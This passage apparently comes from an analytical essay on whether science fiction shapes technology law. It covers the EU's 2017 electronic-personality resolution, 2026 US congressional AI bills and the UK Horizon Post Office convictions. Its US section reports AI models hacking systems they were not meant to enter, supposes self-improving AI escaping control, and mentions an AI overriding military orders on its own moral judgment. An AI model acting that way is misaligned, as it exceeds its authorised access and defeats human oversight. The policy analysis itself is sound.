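Recital A lists Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion (a sculptor whose statue comes to life), Prague's Golem and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. It concludes that "people have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines". This is true, but it concerns people rather than what machines can do, and none of the resolution's requests depends on it.

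Recital T concerns Asimov's laws, which a footnote prints in full. They forbid a robot to harm people, then require it to obey orders and protect itself. Under the recital, the laws must be read as "directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", because they "cannot be converted into machine code". In Asimov's stories the robots themselves are built to obey the laws, so the recital contradicts the main technical premise of the fiction it cites. Developers have since trained language models to follow principles written in ordinary language, though not reliably, so the recital's technical claim is now dated. Its practical message is that people are responsible for what robots do, and paragraph 56 repeats this without mentioning Asimov: for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

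Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had received advice against citing Asimov's laws. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study the committee commissioned, the French law lecturer Nevejans (2016) objected that the laws were a deliberately vague literary device that Asimov never meant for humans. That is a fair reading of Asimov, but it is hard to find any legal harm from the recital that cited him. The voluntary code for engineers annexed to the resolution rests on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, the standard principles of medical ethics.

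### How electronic personality would have worked

European law already made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, and owners or users could be liable for harm they should have foreseen and avoided. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who drafted the resolution, and her colleagues worried that neither rule would cover harm caused by robots that could learn. Suppose a delivery robot learns to cut across a car park and knocks down a pedestrian there. The manufacturer argues that the robot had no defect when it left the factory, and the owner argues that nobody could have foreseen the shortcut. If a court accepts both arguments, the pedestrian may get no compensation.

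In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to study several remedies:

- Producers or owners would have to insure certain robots, as drivers insure cars.
- A compensation fund would pay where no insurance did.
- Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund could have their own liability limited.
- A number in a public register would link each robot to its fund.
- "In the long run", the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

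Parliament did not explain how these pieces would fit together. Presumably the pedestrian would claim against the robot, much as people claim against a company, and the insurer or the fund would pay. The earlier *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016) went further. It would have let the fund collect payments for the robot's work, and it limited claims for property damage, but not for injury, to what the fund held. If a robot with €200,000 in its fund burned down a €500,000 warehouse, the warehouse's owner would be left €300,000 short.

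Under this scheme, the insurance and the fund would provide nearly all the compensation, and Nevejans pointed out that they could do so without making the robot a person. Electronic personality would give victims another defendant to sue, but so would a rule making the owner liable without fault, and Parliament accepted in recital AD that the law could already impose such liability.

### The open letter and the company comparison

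Nevejans later took her objections to the Commission in an open letter, which she wrote in March 2018, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). In an appeal to colleagues published by the technology event SIDO (2018), she said she had modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk. Euronews (2018) reported in April that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it. UP' Magazine puts the number at 220.

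In their letter, quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, the signatories said the proposal rested on an inflated idea of what even the best robots could do, a shallow understanding of how machines learn, and a view of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". The headline mentions only science fiction, but the signatories also blamed the press announcements.

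Supporters replied that legal personality does not imply a mind, since a company can own property and be sued without anyone concluding that it thinks. The Austrian member Evelyn Regner made this point in the debate on the eve of the vote, according to the European Parliament's official record, *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017). She was answering Arne Gericke, a German member who had compared the resolution to a cheap novel, and asked whether he had actually read it. Cato Unbound's *A Gradual Way Forward* (2018) similarly describes electronic personality as a way to settle liability, as legal personality does for an enterprise. Andrejs Mamikins, explaining his vote in favour, tied the idea to compensating victims where humans could not be held fully responsible (European Parliament, *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica*, 2017).

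The supporters were right that the draft did not tie legal personality to consciousness. Nevejans had conceded this in her 2016 study, where she wrote that the draft had a "simple operational objective". A page later, she attributed "a fanciful vision of the robot, inspired by science-fiction novels and cinema" to advocates of legal personality for robots, without naming any of them.

The company comparison still doesn't show that electronic personality was useful. According to the letter, a company differs from a robot because human beings represent and direct it. If people did the same for a robot, the law could hold them responsible instead. The comparison also doesn't settle whether supporters overrated robots. A legal status need not imply any ability, but supporters of electronic personality assumed that robots would soon behave in ways that no manufacturer or owner could foresee.

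The resolution may have exaggerated what robots could do in 2017 but been roughly right about the problem that was coming. Parliament asked for rules on technology foreseeable "in the next 10 to 15 years", so the fair time to judge the resolution is between 2027 and 2032. Nevejans thought a robot could not take part in legal life without a human "pulling its strings", and that this would probably stay true for a long time. It is still true in law, but AI agents that can finish some software tasks lasting several working days already choose many of their own steps, often ones their users can't predict.

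Both sides expressed fears that resemble science fiction. In her study, Nevejans warns that conscious robots might doom humanity through natural selection, and she recommends strict control of research that could produce them. The resemblance alone doesn't show that she or the people she criticised got their ideas from fiction.

### What became law

The Commission showed little enthusiasm from the start. In the debate, Commissioner Carlos Moedas listed existing laws that already covered robots and said officials were reviewing the product liability rules. The National Law Review reports that in May 2017 the Commission announced work on product liability, product safety and insurance for autonomous cars. Its AI strategy of April 2018 did not propose electronic personality. The open letter had appeared only weeks before the strategy, and Moedas's earlier answer suggests that the Commission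 was already moving toward this position before the letter.

Parliament itself later dropped the idea. In October 2020 it recommended making operators liable for damage that high-risk AI causes, according to The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators*. The text it adopted also stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

Three later measures dealt with parts of the same problem:

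| Measure | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Places duties on companies that supply or use AI, according to the risk | Became law in 2024 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Treats software as a product, lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning, and eases the victim's burden of proof in complex cases | Became law in 2024, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
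| AI Liability Directive | Would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation when they sued for negligence | The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 |

The revised directive would give the injured pedestrian a stronger claim against the manufacturer, because a robot that learns to behave dangerously may count as defective. This closes much of the gap Delvaux described without making robots legal persons.

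Nothing in these laws can be clearly traced to fiction. Neither of the two that passed mentions Asimov or creates electronic persons. The nearest candidates are two recommendations to designers in the 2017 annex, that robots should have "kill switches" and that people should be able to tell when they are dealing with a robot. The AI Act has similar rules. People overseeing high-risk systems must be able to stop them, and companies must generally tell users that they are talking to a machine. But factory machines had emergency stop buttons long before 2017, and lawmakers could have written a rule against deceiving customers without any influence from fiction.

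### What a citation proves

A drafter may refer to fiction in an official text as decoration, as a quick way to introduce a subject, or because the fiction shaped the drafter's beliefs. The text usually looks the same in all three cases, so the reference alone proves only that the drafter knew the story. De Cooman and Petit found references to Asimov's laws in many emerging AI laws, but counting them can't show how many drafters drew any of their beliefs from Asimov. The same is true of the films that American legislators mention when they discuss AI.

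Drafts are more informative because they show which parts of a text depend on others. Delvaux's draft of May 2016 differs from the final resolution in several places.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Final text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories in recital A | Frankenstein, Pygmalion, the Golem, Čapek | Identical |
| Asimov's laws | Directed at humans until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | Directed at humans, with no mention of self-awareness |
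| Decisions robots can take | "Independent" | "Quasi-independent" |
| AI surpassing human intellect | Possible within a few decades, perhaps threatening human survival | Possible in the long term |
| A robot that learns more | Other people bear less responsibility | Its trainer bears more responsibility |
| Electronic persons | Have "specific rights and obligations" | Have to make good the damage they cause |

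Members toned down nearly every claim about what robots could do but left recital A, the list of stories, in place. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian member, tried to delete it, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*, but it survived. If the claims had been based on the stories, one would expect members to argue over both together, so the list's survival suggests that it was decorative.

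The draft's clause on self-awareness is the best evidence for the critics, because it implies that Asimov's laws might one day apply to the robots themselves and so treats a plot device as a possible legal code. But Delvaux qualified even that clause with "if ever", and the draft misnamed Asimov's story "Runaround" as "Runabout", which suggests the reference came from memory rather than close study.

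Members used science fiction in different ways during debates. Kallas warned that people who think of robots "in terms of Star Wars and Terminator" get them wrong. Karima Delli, a French member, used films to introduce an ordinary legal question. She said that Hollywood had spent thirty years showing the promise and dangers of technology, citing *Back to the Future* and *Terminator*, then asked who would be liable when a driverless car crashed. Several Czech members mentioned Čapek with national pride. One of them, Dita Charanzová, also complained that it was wrong to mix science fiction with liability, and called electronic persons "pure science fiction".

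In *A European perspective on robot law*, an interview with Weng (2016), Delvaux said that she had studied Latin, Greek and French literature and taught until 1989, which may be enough to explain the resolution's reference to Pygmalion. She said that Robolaw, a legal research project funded by the Commission, had laid the "cornerstone" of Parliament's work, and that electronic personality could come "later, in a second step". The interview is good evidence that the proposals came through lawyers. It is weaker evidence of where her own beliefs came from, since few politicians would tell an interviewer that they learned about robots from films. It also doesn't show where Robolaw's researchers got their beliefs.

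Stronger evidence would come from the committee's working group on robotics, set up in January 2015. Its minutes, early notes and emails might show whether a member proposed electronic personality after hearing from an engineer, a lawyer or a novelist. A false detail about robots that appears in a particular film and in an early draft, but not in the expert reports, would be especially strong evidence of the film's influence.

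The final text's definition of a smart robot might be such a trace. It requires "at least a minor physical support", so it leaves out AI that exists only as software, including the chatbots that most people now think of as AI. Members who pictured AI as an android could easily have chosen this definition, and that picture would have led them to underestimate software. But members who had factories and driverless cars in mind would have written the same definition, and Recital D cites a 29% rise in robot sales in 2014, driven mainly by car parts and electronics manufacturers.

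## American legislators and AI, 2021 to 2026

Unlike the histories of *WarGames* and the European robotics resolution, an experiment could show what legislators would have done without the stories. In late 2021, two political scientists at Purdue University, Schiff and Schiff, ran one on the offices of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators. Working with an AI think tank, they sent each office one of six emails, chosen at random, most of them inviting the legislator to learn more about AI policy and attend a webinar.

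Each email told a story, gave expert information or only described the think tank, and its theme was either technological competition or ethics. One story was about America's rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Schiff and Schiff recorded which offices clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

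If the groups were equal in size, about 134 offices responded to a story and 128 to expert information for every 100 that responded to the background email. The published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, concludes that stories were just as effective as expert information. The researchers registered their plans before the experiment, so they had little room to pick a convenient result afterwards. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economics with offices of both parties.

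This is the best evidence on stories and legislators, but it concerns only an early step. A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an assistant, was curious. It doesn't show that the legislator believed anything new about AI, took a position or voted differently. The stories were also factual and, unlike films, came with an invitation to hear from experts.

Even a true story can mislead. A legislator who remembered only one wrongful arrest based on facial recognition might underestimate the technology's accuracy, because a single case doesn't show how often it fails. To test the claim about entertainment, researchers would need to add a fictional story and a few questions about what AI can do.

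### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In 2023 President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about". That October Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. An opinion article on Fox News treats the episode as a prominent example of policy based on fiction.

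Reed's remark supports a much weaker claim. By his account, Biden was already worried about AI, but worry is not a belief about what AI can do. Reed didn't say that the film convinced Biden that AI could do something he had thought impossible, or that Biden asked an expert whether the plot could happen, as Reagan did after *WarGames*.

The dates also suggest that the film had little influence on Biden's AI policy. It opened in American cinemas in July 2023, after Biden had met the heads of leading AI companies in May and a group of outside experts in June. On 21 July, seven companies announced voluntary safety commitments that they had negotiated with the White House. Reed also told the Associated Press that Biden had seen AI-generated images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Both were more accurate examples than the Entity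 of what AI could do at the time.

Most of the order has no counterpart in the film. It dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs, and it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The closest match is the order's definition of a potentially dangerous model, which covers models that could evade human control through deception. But it also covers models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI researchers had warned about all three dangers before the film came out. A historian would want to see a draft written before the screening without the clause on human control, and some sign of why the drafters added it, before crediting the film.

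The film may still have made the subject more vivid for Biden or made him more willing to sign a long order, and Reed's remark is consistent with either effect. But Reed may have told the story to a reporter because it was entertaining.

### What film references in Congress are for

No one seems to have systematically counted references to fiction in congressional hearings on AI. Most known examples are ones that journalists found quotable, so they probably overstate how often legislators talk about films.

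A word search of the transcripts would be a poor substitute for a proper count. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called for urgent regulation because the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" but already here. He used the phrase to deny that the danger was fictional, despite the accusation in the Fox News article that he equated fiction with fact. A search for "science fiction" would still count his remark as a sign of fiction's influence. Coders would have to read each passage and decide, by rules fixed in advance, whether the speaker took a belief about AI from a story, used the story to illustrate a belief from elsewhere, or was joking.

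*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable held by a House subcommittee on 16 April 2026. After an executive on the panel explained how their company used AI to automate its factories, Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri called it "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen". He meant this as a compliment, and later asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms. If Burlison overestimated the factory, the executive's description is a likelier cause than Star Trek.

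Representative Eli Crane of Arizona asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Many films have that plot, but Crane didn't name any. Members were also worried by Anthropic's recent announcement that it was restricting its Mythos model to selected customers because the model appeared able to get past conventional cybersecurity.

Representative John McGuire of Virginia made a more definite claim about AI's capabilities, that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had reached its own moral conclusion. This resembles HAL's disobedience in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but people also see a mild version of it when a chatbot refuses a request, so the resemblance is weak evidence that McGuire got the idea from the film. Other members raised subjects with no obvious link to a film, including sensitive government data in chatbots,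 fake pornography and AI's energy use.

Some references express a fear of the people in charge of AI rather than a belief about what it can do. When Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky invoked George Orwell at a hearing in May 2023, he was mainly accusing the government of using AI to monitor and suppress lawful speech, as WUKY's *Sen. Paul issues dire warning about government use of artificial intelligence* (2023) reports.

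Senator Ted Cruz of Texas came closest to repeating Reagan's question. In 2025, according to Tribune News Service, he asked Elon Musk how likely AI was to take over the world as in the *Terminator* films. Musk, who runs an AI company, put the probability at 10% to 20% within ten years. It was reasonable for Cruz to use the film to specify a capability and then ask how likely it was. Musk's answer would alarm most people, but Cruz, who had tried that year to block state regulation of AI, did not become an advocate of strict rules.

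Many of the references to science fiction in the September 2026 debate came from headline writers. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) and Lower's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) both put "Terminator" fears in their headlines. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy's own worst case was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable until people can no longer control it. Both films and AI researchers have used this idea.

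Two days earlier, a headline had quoted the line "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping" (Hale, 2026, *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*). Frankenstein keeps his creation secret for most of the novel. The line is effective because AI's makers were instead warning the public, so the fiction illustrates a claim that came from the companies.

Some film references do make claims about capability, as an older case shows. At a 2013 Senate hearing on threats from space, a senator cited *Armageddon*, in which a team tries to blow up an asteroid before it hits Earth. Joan Johnson-Freese, a professor at the Naval War College, testified that the film did not accurately show how America should respond. A witness can correct a legislator's mistaken idea during a hearing, but only if the legislator voices it and the witness is willing to contradict them.

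### Does fiction push Congress toward bans and licences?

The *Armageddon* story comes from *Policymakers, Don’t Take Your Clues from “Techno-pocalypse” Movies*, published in 2016 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. ITIF argued that "paranoia about evil machines" had run through popular culture for 200 years, and that policymakers who fixated on film disasters could slow innovation and make it harder to fund AI research.

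Lawyers have taken the argument further. They argue that decades of films about murderous machines make audiences think badly of AI, and so make drastic policies look attractive, such as a pause in development, a moratorium set by law, or a new federal agency that licenses advanced systems. They warn that a pause may be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer whatever arrangement is already in force (status quo bias), and that licensing may protect established companies from competitors or leave the country behind its rivals. They conclude that legislators should allow for the influence of science fiction before they decide.

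The drawbacks of a pause are worth debating, but they don't depend on where its supporters got their views. A pause would be just as hard to lift if every legislator who voted for it had learned about AI in a laboratory. The surveys described earlier also found little connection between watching science fiction and opposing AI, so the claim about audiences is not well supported.

Congress has also made few decisions about AI that fiction could have influenced. In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he could not name a law with "any guardrails on AI" that House Republican leaders had passed that term (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). Any influence of fiction on federal lawmaking would have to appear in bills that had not passed. By September there were several, and their sponsors had given reasons for them.

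| Proposal | What it would do | What sponsors cited |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Require a shutdown mechanism and let the government order its use | OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked a repository of computer code |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Ban AI that surpasses human abilities and create a federal agency | AI company leaders' admissions that they don't fully understand or control the technology |
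| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Require a kill switch, operated by the company | The risk that self-improving AI escapes control |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Groups of AI agents hacking public websites |

PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the plan from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas combines a ban with a new agency. Critics of science fiction should worry about this plan most because it combines the two. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that Sanders renewed his demand for a pause. He based his case on the AI industry's statements rather than on films. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he pointed out that the people who run the biggest AI firms openly admit to gaps in their understanding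 of it.

Sponsors choose reasons that will win support for their bills, so even a senator who feared AI because of films would cite a hacking incident. The timing of a bill is harder to fake than the stated reasons for it. Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026 in light of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry and accused his employer and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Reuters reporter Rozen found that his announcement drew responses from lawmakers who seldom took part in AI debates, and a broader reaction than earlier warnings from staff at the two companies.

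A year after his question about the *Terminator*, Cruz was working on an AI safety bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) links the bill's momentum to Coxon's warning, which "jolted awake" some lawmakers. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) stresses the cyber incidents. Cruz had known the film for years, so something else must explain the change, but his case alone can't show whether it was the warning, the incidents or the approaching election.

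The incidents explain less about the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. In a letter quoted by Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, the two senators wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. But the bill already existed, so the incidents explain why the senators were pressing for a vote, not why the bill was written. In January, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had been basing his opposition to AI companies on children's safety, lost jobs and electricity prices (Axios, *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, 2026), none of which depends on AI turning against humans.

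Companies' warnings also track the mood in Congress better than films do. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that if AI went wrong "it can go quite wrong". By 2025, as *A live look at the Senate AI hearing* recounts, the discussion had turned from restraining AI to building more of it, and Altman called requiring government approval before a model's release "disastrous". In September 2026 he was again among the executives asking for oversight. Hollywood's portrayals of killer machines hardly changed in those three years, so they can't by themselves explain why the debate shifted back and forth.

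Those films could still have prepared the ground, if members who had grown up with HAL and Skynet were quicker to believe Coxon.

### Constituents

Voters are another possible cause. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from the public with messages on the subject from members of Congress, covering the two Congresses that sat from 2017 to early 2021. It used time-series models to test whether a rise in one group's messages predicted a later rise in the other's, beyond what the second group's own past messages would predict.

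Members of Congress tended to write more about AI after the public did, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic side. More public discussion of ethics did not predict more from Congress. If frightening films influenced voters, and voters influenced Congress, one might have expected Congress to follow public discussion of something other than economics. The test is indirect, because Schiff sorted messages into economic, geopolitical and ethical themes, with no separate theme for machines that escape control. News events could also have prompted both groups to post, with the public responding faster.

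Congress's priorities in late September 2026 fit his result. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, despite all the talk of a threat to humanity.

Films may still influence legislators indirectly, through the opinions of voters, as the Royal Society's report allowed. According to a headline in the newspaper that ran Anadolu Agency's report, most Americans in one poll saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. The poll doesn't show where that fear came from, and by then voters had also heard it from the people who build AI.

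### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

Someone who calls a danger "science fiction" may mean that no current system could cause it. That can be true, and saying so saves time. But people often use the label without looking at any evidence, and a legislator who does this can underestimate AI.

In a 2017 interview with the founders of the congressional AI Caucus, published as NPR's *Lawmakers*, Representative Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, said his generation thought of *2001: A Space Odyssey* when they thought of AI, and "that is not the AI we know right now". He was right about AI in 2017. But he also rejected Musk's warning that AI could take over the world, saying "That won't happen" and explaining that these were machines that learned over time from what they had done. His explanation described how the machines worked but did not establish a limit on what they might learn to do.

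HAL shows why a film's portrayal of AI is better judged one ability at a time than accepted or rejected as a whole. HAL talks fluently, plays chess, reads lips and murders astronauts. In 2017 computers already played chess better than any human, and by 2023 millions of people were holding fluent conversations with them. A legislator who had dismissed HAL as fiction in 2017 would have been surprised by how soon computers could talk fluently.

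Olson's co-founder John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, handled the comparison better. He mentioned the *Terminator* films and drones that might kill 10,000 people in half a minute, then argued that there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" first, including rules made jointly by government and industry. His argument is about the risk itself, so later events can count against it. Fox News reported that Congress had passed no legislation to add guardrails to AI development by September 2026.

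The science fiction label also appeared after a real incident. On 29 July 2026, six days after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the Washington Examiner published an opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). It imagined an AI that disables air traffic control, attacks the electricity grid and locks out its operators, and described the bill as inspired by "science fiction scenarios like this". The imagined attack went far beyond anything OpenAI had disclosed, but OpenAI's models had hacked another organisation's systems, and the sponsors cited that incident. A kill switch may be a bad idea, as the article's title contends, but critics would have to show that regardless of whether the bill resembled a film.

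The Fox News opinion article argues that fictional AI should stay out of policy altogether because its abilities are so different from those of real systems that comparison is pointless. That rule would exclude too much in the case of the Entity. The Entity is sentient and nearly all-powerful, which no real system is known to be, but it also breaks into computers its makers never meant it to enter, and AI companies were reporting cases of that by 2026. It would be more useful to set the film aside and ask, for one ability at a time, whether real systems have it as of a given date.

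There is no good evidence that the label has decided a vote in Congress. Paul blocked Kennedy's bill by objecting to unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. He argued that the mandate was too broad and asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that Congress should not smother innovation. President Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and compared it with political accusations against himself, not with a film. Sloan and Jalonick (2026), in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, report that he also called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy".

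In his posts, Trump dismissed the danger as firmly as any mention of *The Terminator* could have. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that two weeks later he still announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that included internal and external reviews of the technology. The clearest case of the label delaying a decision remains the disarmament organisations' early reluctance to campaign against autonomous weapons.

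### Whether briefings change minds

Expert briefings are the obvious way to correct any false beliefs legislators hold about AI, whether from films or elsewhere, and Congress has tried them on a large scale. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised three briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and campaigners. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) describes a Congress that still knew little about AI and was not close to passing a large bill.

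The briefings may have corrected senators' beliefs without producing a law, since a senator can understand AI well and still oppose regulating it. Nobody seems to have tested senators' knowledge before and after the briefings, or compared those who attended with similar colleagues who didn't.

Testimony can at least change how legislators talk. At a 2025 House hearing on competition with China, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was among "the largest existential threats that we face right now". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* interpreted such remarks as a sign of awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. Tokuda's words can be traced to a witness, but no one has shown a similar link between a legislator's words and a film. Members' staff often prepare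 questions from written testimony, however, so her remark may reflect what she had read that week rather than a settled view.

What lawmakers hear about AI's dangers also depends on which expert they ask. When Crane asked about destruction at the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety. Musk had given Cruz odds of destruction of up to one in five. Sanders arranged for Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to brief senators of both parties privately on 16 September (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*), and a senator who attended would probably have heard a more worried answer than Atkinson's.

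General Vessey could answer Reagan because the question was about computers that already existed. An expert can likewise tell a legislator whether current AI agents can hack a website. But well-informed people disagree in their forecasts of whether AI will escape human control within ten years, and an expert can explain that disagreement but can't look up the answer.

Reaching the legislators who most need information is another problem. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, legislatures with few staff and short sessions, which have the least expert help of their own, responded less than well-resourced ones. More encouragingly, offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond.

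The same method could test briefings properly. Researchers could offer a briefing to a random half of the state legislators who wanted one, ask both halves a few months later what AI systems could do on a given date, and track the bills they sponsored and the votes they cast. They could also have a third group watch a film, to see whether the film or the briefing had more effect.

Briefings might improve legislators' beliefs but change few votes, because ignorance isn't always the obstacle. On 16 September, the day of Sanders's briefing, Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, and Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told Raw Story that even colleagues who wanted a federal law to override some state rules on AI couldn't agree on how far it should go. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained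 the inaction more bluntly, saying "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

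## A television drama and the British Post Office convictions

Entertainment can also correct a false belief about technology. In January 2024 the British broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama based on the true story of people who went to court over money that only a faulty computer system had reported missing. Within a week of the last episode the government promised a law to clear those who had been convicted, and Parliament passed it that May. But the courts had established the facts years earlier, so it's unclear how much the drama added.

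### The Horizon convictions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most branches. Errors in the software sometimes made a branch appear short of money, and the Post Office made sub-postmasters repay these false shortfalls, ended their contracts or took them to court. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself, which English law allows private organisations to do.

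Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, was one of the people convicted. She had to pay the Post Office £36,000 that she did not owe. Alan Bates, the Mr Bates of the title, lost his contract in 2003 over a false shortfall and founded a campaign group in 2009.

Prosecutors and courts overestimated how reliable the Horizon software's accounts were, and this mistake led to the convictions. The law encouraged their belief in the software, and nothing suggests that anyone got it from films or television.

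### Why courts trusted the computer

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer document in court had to show that there was no good reason to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in a 1999 Act, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), and the change took effect in 2000. The lawyer Green explains in *Computer says guilty* (2023) that an older rule from case law then returned, under which courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

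The Post Office started prosecuting people on Horizon evidence in the same year. It had argued for the change in its response to the Law Commission's consultation, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Any organisation that often prosecuted people using computer records would have liked a rule that made them easier to use, so the Post Office's support for the change doesn't show that it expected Horizon to go wrong.

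In theory, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it worked. But sub-postmasters who suspected a fault could usually see only the figures on a screen in their own branch. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known errors, and the Post Office, which was accusing them, failed to disclose faults during prosecutions. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so no jury considered whether Horizon's figures were right in their cases.

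The presumption also makes it easy to confuse whether a system usually works with whether it was right in the case before the court. Suppose that in 100,000 monthly branch accounts, the software creates a false shortfall in 100 and theft causes a real one in 50. The software gets 99.9% of the accounts right. But the Post Office investigates only the 150 shortfalls, and two-thirds of those are false. A witness could truthfully tell a jury that the system almost never makes mistakes, even though the defendant is probably innocent.

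Some respondents to a government consultation blamed the prosecution's failure to hand over evidence rather than the presumption, the justice minister Baroness Levitt told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). They have a point, because a defendant with Horizon's error records could have raised a real doubt and shifted the burden of proof. But the presumption also helped the Post Office keep those records out of court, which would have been much harder if it had been obliged to prove that Horizon worked.

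### What was known before the broadcast

Horizon's faults were public knowledge before the drama aired in January 2024. Journalists had been reporting on the affair for about 14 years. Bates and 554 other claimants had sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained errors that could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office agreed to pay the claimants £57.75 million, but legal fees left them with little of it. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, including Hamilton's, and a public inquiry was already under way.

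Nine experts had also warned the government in November 2020 that the presumption was unsafe, in a report that Alex Chalk, then a junior justice minister, had requested. The Law Society Gazette quotes their objection that the presumption suggests "a binary question of whether the computer is working or not". Chalk was justice secretary by the time ITV broadcast the drama.

Even so, by the start of 2024 the courts had overturned fewer than 100 of the more than 900 convictions. Each person had to appeal separately, and many were reluctant to go back to court. This slow procedure was the remaining obstacle, and ministers already had the information they needed to change it.

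### The broadcast and the Act

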